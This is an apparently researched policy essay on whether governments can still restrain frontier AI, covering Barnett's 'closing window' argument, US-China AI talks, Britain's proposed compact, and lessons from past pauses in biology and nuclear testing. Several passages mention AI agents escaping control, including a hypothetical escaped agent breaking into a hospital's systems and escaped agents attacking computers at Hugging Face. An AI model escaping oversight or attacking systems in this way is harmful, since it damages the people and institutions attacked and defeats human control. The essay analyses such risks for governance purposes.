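In *The Closing Window* (August 2026), Barnett, who helped write that agreement, argues that governments may lose the ability to restrain AI before they decide to restrain it. He describes 15 ways this could happen, in four groups, and judges how easily governments could reverse each one.

| Group | What could happen | Could governments reverse it? |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Chips or chip factories spread too widely to track, or someone defeats the monitoring | Difficult for the spread of chips and factories; possible for monitoring |
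| Training thresholds | Algorithms improve, new kinds of AI appear, developers train across many small sites, or limits on research fail | Almost impossible for algorithms and new kinds of AI; difficult for the rest |
| Dangerous models | A developer trains or releases a catastrophically dangerous model, or releases one that can survive without people | Almost impossible |
| Politics | Society comes to depend on AI, companies gain influence, states refuse inspection or enforcement, or the balance of power changes | Difficult for dependence and the balance of power; possible for the rest |

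He concentrates on training mainly because a finished model is much harder to control. A developer may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train a frontier model, but somebody else can run it on a few. The weights of the leading open models take up about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Training also leaves many copies of the weights on different chips, and no country has a reliable way to prove to another that it has deleted them all. Once a dangerous model exists, inspectors would have to watch even small groups of chips to be sure nobody was running it.

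Barnett wants governments to take several steps now, none of which would halt AI development. They would find out where AI chips are, require location checks in new ones, and encourage small customers to rent computing power instead of buying it. They would also pay for research on monitoring, make companies report their models' capabilities, and exchange information with rivals. Carlsmith similarly advises developing the means to slow or stop AI development before deciding whether to use them.

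The argument is most convincing about events that nobody can undo, such as publishing the weights of a dangerous model. It is less helpful on timing, because Barnett gives no dates or probabilities and admits that governments may recognise a point of no return only after passing it. He also counts a model as catastrophically dangerous if someone could modify it into a dangerous one, which could cover almost any frontier model. A government that accepts his argument has a good reason to track chips but still doesn't know when to stop training.

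Two of his recommendations are also in tension. He would keep chip-making equipment out of countries unlikely to accept inspection, and he wants the United States and China to build trust. China's Foreign Ministry already calls US export controls "economic coercion". If the controls lead China to build a complete chip industry of its own, inspectors will have more factories to monitor and will need China's consent to do so.

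### What would enforcement cost?

Scher and colleagues list several disadvantages of their proposed agreement, and critics would add others. The most obvious is how intrusive it would be. Governments would track fairly small groups of chips, question scientists about their work and ask to enter military sites. Barnett replies that the United States and the Soviet Union accepted invasive inspections of nuclear sites under the START treaties despite deep mistrust. That precedent is more relevant to counting chips than to searching for hidden models, because a file is much easier to copy or conceal than a missile.

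Inspectors might also learn commercial or military secrets. A device that reported only whether a chip was training a model would reveal less than an inspector reading the company's code, and satellite images and electricity records would reveal even less. Until such devices are reliable, a country would have to choose between exposing more of its secrets and trusting its rival more than it wants to.

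Enforcement would concentrate power as well. The agreement's executive council would begin with only the United States and China, which fits poorly with China's insistence on the United Nations. Barnett adds that in extreme cases enforcement might require military force. Scher and colleagues admit that their plan creates some risk of authoritarian control but think that racing creates more. They cannot test that judgement, and countries without a seat on the council might reasonably disagree.

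The benefits lost to a halt depend on how long it lasts. If 0.75% of people die each year, the figure Carlsmith uses, people now alive would have a 14% chance of dying during a 20-year halt, before a safe superintelligence arrived to prevent such deaths. Scher and colleagues say many experts believe there is a 10% risk of extinction. If a halt removed that risk, it would be worthwhile for people now alive only if it lasted less than about 14 years. Scher and colleagues think the risk is higher, and anyone who counts future generations would accept a longer halt. People would also keep the benefits of existing AI and of smaller, approved models. Even so, a halt lasting decades needs a much stronger case than a delay of a year or two.

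### What the governments have agreed so far

American and Chinese officials have reached a few narrow understandings. The two countries agreed in Peru in November 2024 to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons, according to the Los Angeles Times. In September 2026, Bessent and China's vice-premier, He Lifeng, led the first round of a new dialogue on AI. After the summit in Washington that month, both governments announced that they would continue the dialogue and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official texts, which are nearly identical, though the White House calls the technology "super intelligence".

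The channel could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. For example, if an escaped American AI agent broke into a Chinese hospital's computers, Chinese officials might mistake it for a deliberate attack. For the channel to work, the governments have to define what counts as an incident and decide who answers the call. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each country would first need to make its own companies report serious incidents.

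The United States and China had settled on 27 November for their next round of AI talks, according to udn's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, but it is unclear whether the meeting took place. *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, by 玉渊谭天, a social media account linked to Chinese state television, reported that people close to the Chinese side expected the talks to cover how to classify risks, which incidents to report and how quickly, and how to include more countries. Bessent wanted to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*.

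When Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen eight days before that date, they agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to Bessent. VOA notes that no written statement from the talks included this. Neither government has agreed to limit training, and Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told The Straits Times that an arms control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". The claim that the two countries will not slow down together is therefore true for now, but they have started to discuss testing and incident reports, which a later agreement would need.

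Britain is trying to involve more countries. On 30 November, Prime Minister Andy Burnham told a parliamentary committee that he wanted the G20, a group of major economies that includes the United States and China, to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* sets out the compact's four aims. People should be able to direct AI and step in when it goes wrong, developers should disclose risks and report incidents quickly, independent experts should check their work, and the public should benefit. These aims overlap with the reporting and outside checks that Barnett recommends, but do not include a limit on training or capability.

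Burnham relied on a letter from the AI Security Institute, which found no reliable evidence that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems. He hopes to conclude the compact at a summit in Manchester on 27 and 28 November 2027 but acknowledged that the world could not wait that long to act, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. Trump's opposition to international rules is a serious obstacle. The institute plans to publish draft standards before the mid-December G20 leaders' summit in Miami, where Trump and Xi are also due to hold their fourth meeting of the year.

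## How did voluntary pauses and legal bans work for other technologies?

Nobody has yet seen how a legal limit on AI training works in practice, so the evidence has to come from other technologies. The four cases below are recombinant DNA, nuclear testing, experiments that make viruses more transmissible, and heritable human gene editing. In each, scientists or governments first stopped some activity voluntarily, and binding rules followed.

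### Recombinant DNA

Scientists make recombinant DNA by joining pieces of DNA from different organisms. In the early 1970s they learned to put it into *E. coli*, a bacterium that commonly lives in the human gut. Paul Berg, an American biochemist, had already held back one of his experiments with a tumour virus after a colleague warned him that it might endanger laboratory workers. In *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, published in July 1974, Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and colleagues asked scientists worldwide to defer two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other would link DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause cancer, to DNA that copies itself in bacteria.

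They admitted that they were acting on "potential rather than demonstrated risk" and that some worthwhile experiments might never happen. They also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, to set up a committee to write guidelines, and called for an international meeting early the next year. Many scientists protested, but everyone observed the pause, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. No inspector checked compliance, but the field was small, and a scientist who broke the pause could hardly have published the results without revealing it.

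The pause lasted seven months. In February 1975, about 150 scientists met at Asilomar in California and agreed, though not unanimously, that most of the work should resume. The *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* recommended matching safeguards to the estimated risk, starting with strict ones and relaxing them if experience allowed. The scientists continued to defer the most dangerous experiments, such as copying toxin genes.

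NIH took another 16 months to issue its guidelines. Donald Fredrickson, then its director, recalls that by then the Asilomar agreements were "losing their hold on the scientists" and some communities were threatening to regulate or prohibit the research themselves (Fredrickson, in *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States*). The guidelines of June 1976 assigned each type of experiment a level of physical protection, from ordinary good practice up to airlocks and showers on exit. For some experiments, they also required bacteria so weakened that only about one in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory.

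A scientist who ignored the guidelines could lose NIH funding. At first the guidelines bound only research that NIH supported, though other federal agencies later adopted them (Congressional Research Service, 1982). They had no legal effect on private companies, according to the Commerce Department's *Questions and Answers regarding the Accelerated Processing of Recombinant DNA Inventions*. In 1977 and 1978, members of Congress introduced 12 bills to regulate the research, but scientists lobbied against them and none became law.

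The guidelines also turned out to be stricter than necessary. Fredrickson writes that they needed revision within six months, partly because the molecular biologists who drafted them had consulted too few experts on infection. Those experts knew how unlikely the laboratory strain of *E. coli* was to cause an epidemic. But NIH had not included a procedure for revising the guidelines, so they stayed almost unchanged until January 1979, when a new version exempted many harmless experiments.

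NIH now wants to replace its guidelines, which it first issued fifty years ago. Under the draft in NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026), the new rules would cover all research with biohazards at any institution that receives NIH money, even if someone else pays for the project. Institutions that take no NIH money would still not have to follow the rules.

Asilomar is the favorite example of advocates of self-regulation. It shows that scientists can stop work promptly and resume it under rules, but not that they prevented a disaster, because the dangers they feared proved to be small.

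### Nuclear testing

The Soviet Union announced a halt to its nuclear tests in March 1958, and the United States and Britain stopped at the end of October, after a last series of American explosions in Nevada. The Soviet Union conducted two more tests in early November and then stopped too. According to Time, the United States and Britain promised to stop for one year, provided the Soviet Union set off no explosion that Western monitors could detect.

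The halt hindered American research on compact weapons with less fallout, Time reported in 1959. That year, President Eisenhower extended it for two months over the objections of the Defense Department and the Atomic Energy Commission. He had long seen a political benefit in a moratorium, saying in a 1954 meeting quoted by the National Security Archive that accepting one could put the Russians "on the spot". After 1959 the United States declared itself free to resume testing but did not do so.

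All three countries were meanwhile negotiating a permanent ban in Geneva. According to the U.S. State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII*, they quarrelled over inspections, and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, regarded more than three a year as spying. Monitors could detect a large explosion in the open air from far away, but could not reliably tell a small underground one from an earthquake. By 1961 some American officials suspected the Soviet Union was testing secretly, but they had no way to find out.

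On 30 August 1961 the Soviet Union announced that it was resuming nuclear tests. After three Soviet explosions in the first days of September, President Kennedy ordered American underground tests to resume. The Soviet series was so large that the government must have prepared it while the talks were still under way. A Soviet negotiator, Semyon Tsarapkin, said that the United States was ahead in weapons development and that his country could not let it keep that advantage. He was justifying a decision that had angered much of the world, so this may not have been the whole reason. Still, a country that thinks it is behind has more to gain from ending a freeze.

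The 1963 treaty banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. It did not ban underground tests, because Khrushchev had by then refused to allow any inspections. A country that wanted to withdraw had to give three months' notice, which would make a surprise like the one in 1961 harder.

After signing the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere but kept developing them. American officials were already preparing larger underground tests in August 1963, and the United States carried out more tests after the treaty than before it. France and China did not sign, and tested in the atmosphere until 1974 and 1980 respectively. The treaty set no penalty for a breach. It probably lasted because everyone could see a violation and each country could go on testing underground.

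### Experiments that make viruses more transmissible

In a gain-of-function experiment, scientists give an organism a new ability. In 2011, Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in the United States each altered bird flu so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. In January 2012, 39 flu researchers, including both of them, agreed to stop this kind of work for 60 days. They extended the pause to a year and then ended it themselves, except in countries whose governments had not yet settled their safety rules. The pause stopped follow-up experiments, but both teams published their existing results in 2012.

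After accidents at US government laboratories, the White House stopped funding in October 2014 for experiments that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous. It could only ask scientists with private money to stop. The funding pause ended in December 2017, when health officials began reviewing each such project before funding it.

President Trump ordered stricter rules in May 2025. Reason (2025) noted that the deadlines passed without a new policy, and the government completed one only in July 2026. The NIH director called it the first explicit prohibition of dangerous gain-of-function research (Bhattacharya (2026), in *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*). The policy bars federal money for research with any of seven results, such as helping a pathogen spread or reviving an extinct one, if the research could seriously harm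 society. The virologist Simon Wain-Hobson, a critic of such research, thinks it covers experiments like Fouchier's and Kawaoka's (Wain-Hobson (2026), in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*). An independent board reviews borderline projects, and scientists who fail to report prohibited work can lose federal funding for up to five years.

The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) is a condition of federal funding, and it only encourages institutions without that funding to follow similar procedures. It acknowledges in a footnote that stopping the research at all US organisations would require a new statute.

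The US policy on high-risk life sciences research may also stop work that isn't very dangerous. The Chinese outlet Huxiu reports that officials suspended 40 projects in 2025, about half of them related to tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long wanted stricter oversight, told Huxiu that the wording is so vague that the policy could prove too loose or too strict. Infection Control Today's *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?* (2026) reports that other experts fear the limits will leave the country less prepared for outbreaks. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) told scientists that the suspended projects would stay paused until the agency had its own rules for applying the policy.

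### Heritable gene editing

Heritable gene editing changes the DNA of an embryo, egg or sperm, and the person born can pass the change on to their children. Many European countries had banned it before CRISPR, a cheap and precise editing tool, made it practical. In March 2015, Paul Berg, David Baltimore and other scientists urged researchers not to attempt it in patients. That December, the organisers of an international summit in Washington called it irresponsible to proceed until the safety problems were solved and society broadly agreed. Laboratories could still edit embryos for research, as long as they did not use them to start a pregnancy. No one monitored fertility clinics across borders to check that they complied.

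In November 2018 He Jiankui, a scientist in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to make them resistant to HIV. Some American scientists had known about his plans but not made them public. A third edited child was born later. In December 2019 a Chinese court found that he had used forged ethics documents and sentenced him to three years in prison and a fine of three million yuan for practising medicine illegally.

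Chinese ministries had forbidden such pregnancies since 2003, but their rules carried no serious penalty, so the court had to rely on a law written for unlicensed doctors. In March 2021, China made it a specific crime to implant an edited embryo, punishable by up to seven years in prison in the worst cases. The new law gives other scientists a much stronger reason to refrain, but it applies only in China, and no punishment could reverse the changes to the children's DNA.

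### Comparing the four cases

| | Recombinant DNA | Nuclear tests | Virus experiments | Heritable gene editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Who stopped** | Molecular biologists worldwide | United States, Soviet Union and Britain | 39 flu researchers | Most scientists in the field |
| **What they gave up** | Two kinds of experiment | All nuclear tests | Follow-up work on transmissible bird flu | Pregnancies with edited embryos |
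| **Who could check** | Colleagues, informally | Foreign monitors, except for small underground tests | Colleagues and funders, informally | Local ethics committees |
| **How long it held** | 7 months | About 34 months | About a year | About 3 years |
| **What ended it** | A conference that agreed on safeguards | Soviet decision to resume | The researchers' own decision | One scientist's secret project |
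| **Binding rule** | NIH funding conditions, 1976 | Treaty, 1963 | US funding pause, 2014 to 2017; funding ban, 2026 | Chinese criminal law, 2021 |
| **What the rule changed** | Required safeguards in funded laboratories | Ended open-air tests by the three countries | Stopped or delayed federally funded projects | Created a specific crime with prison terms |
| **What it left out** | Private laboratories | Underground tests; countries that didn't sign | Institutions without federal money | Other countries |

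These four cases cannot prove a general rule, and they are a biased sample because people did stop for a while in each of them. Many calls for restraint fail at once, as the 2023 letter asking AI companies to pause did. Still, the length of a pause seems to be a poor measure of its success. The recombinant DNA pause was the shortest, but it ended with safeguards that most of the field accepted. The moratorium on nuclear tests lasted almost five times as long and ended in the largest explosions ever made.

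Each of the binding rules was narrower than a full ban and left a way to continue the work. In the American biology cases, officials relied on scientists' need for grants. That would give officials little power over AI companies, which can raise money from investors instead.

### Boeing and the 737 MAX

A binding rule can also fail because the regulator relies on the company to apply it. US law requires the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to certify new airliners as safe, but the agency lets manufacturers' employees do much of the work, as Boeing's did for the 737 MAX. The plane's new flight software, MCAS, could push the nose down repeatedly because of a single faulty sensor. Two of the planes crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people.

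Homeland Security Newswire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* calls the Boeing 737 MAX case a failure of self-regulation, in which pressure to catch up with Airbus led Boeing to hide the plane's limitations. Boeing later admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS. But the plane was also subject to legal limits. The FAA had the power to refuse certification but lacked accurate information about the plane.

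Delegation can be reasonable. Flying became very safe while the FAA practised it, and Boeing's engineers knew more about the plane than officials did. In 2020, Congress kept the system but made manufacturers disclose more about critical software and gave the FAA the power to approve the employees who act for it. An AI regulator would also have to decide whether to delegate, because developers run most of the tests on their own models. It could let them continue if it could repeat the important tests and inspect the records.

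### How well does the comparison with AI hold?

Only a few companies can train a frontier model, which makes AI more like nuclear testing in 1958 than like gene editing, where many laboratories had the necessary skill. Members of a small group can negotiate with and monitor each other. But France, which was not part of the testing moratorium, tested its first bomb while it was in effect, and as training gets cheaper, more companies will be able to train frontier models outside any agreement.

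AI companies have much more money at stake than Berg and his colleagues did. Genentech, the first company to build a business on recombinant DNA, was not founded until 1976. Homeland Security Newswire argues that scientific rivals may be able to restrain themselves but commercial rivals rarely do. OpenAI and Anthropic did hold back in 2026, though only for weeks. The nuclear powers stopped testing for almost three years with far more than profit at stake, so a strong incentive to continue doesn't make a stop impossible. However, they stopped while they hoped for a treaty, and AI companies have no comparable negotiation to wait for.

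AI compares worst with atmospheric nuclear tests in how easily outsiders can detect it. A training run produces no fallout, and outsiders cannot easily tell it from ordinary use of the same chips. In this respect it resembles an underground test, which negotiators left out of the 1963 treaty because they could not agree on inspections.

Technologies that need rare inputs are easier to restrict, and frontier AI training needs advanced chips, as a bomb needs enriched uranium or plutonium. Recombinant DNA and CRISPR need only materials that many laboratories can buy. The similarity to uranium ends once a model is trained, because people can copy the model without those chips, much as an altered virus can replicate without the scientist who altered it.

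Trial and error is riskier when a technology's harm can spread widely. A faulty airliner can kill the people on board and some on the ground, but regulators can ground the rest of the fleet, as they did in March 2019. He Jiankui's experiment put three children and their descendants at risk. An escaped virus could infect people in every country, and escaped AI agents can attack distant computers, as they did at Hugging Face. Rules that leave out some developers are therefore more dangerous for AI than for aircraft.

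AI also differs from all four cases because the technology itself keeps changing. Biologists could relax their rules because years of work with the same bacteria showed they were fairly harmless. A developer that has used one AI model safely has learned less about the next, which may have new abilities.

### Do such comparisons mislead?

A sceptic could say that history offers examples to support any opinion. People who trust scientists cite Asilomar, and people who want criminal law cite He Jiankui. The outcomes also depended on circumstances that nobody can arrange for AI. The laboratory strain of *E. coli* happened to be weak, and Kennedy and Khrushchev returned to arms control more urgently after the Cuban missile crisis brought them close to war. On this view, the way to judge whether AI companies will keep a promise is to study the companies themselves.

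That is a good reason not to predict the length of an AI pause from the length of a nuclear one. But a voluntary pause in any field of technology binds only those who agree to it, and only while they choose to continue. People who pause should therefore decide at the outset what will end the pause and who will write the rules that follow. Berg and his colleagues did both in a one-page letter, while OpenAI's pause in September 2026 left both decisions with the company.
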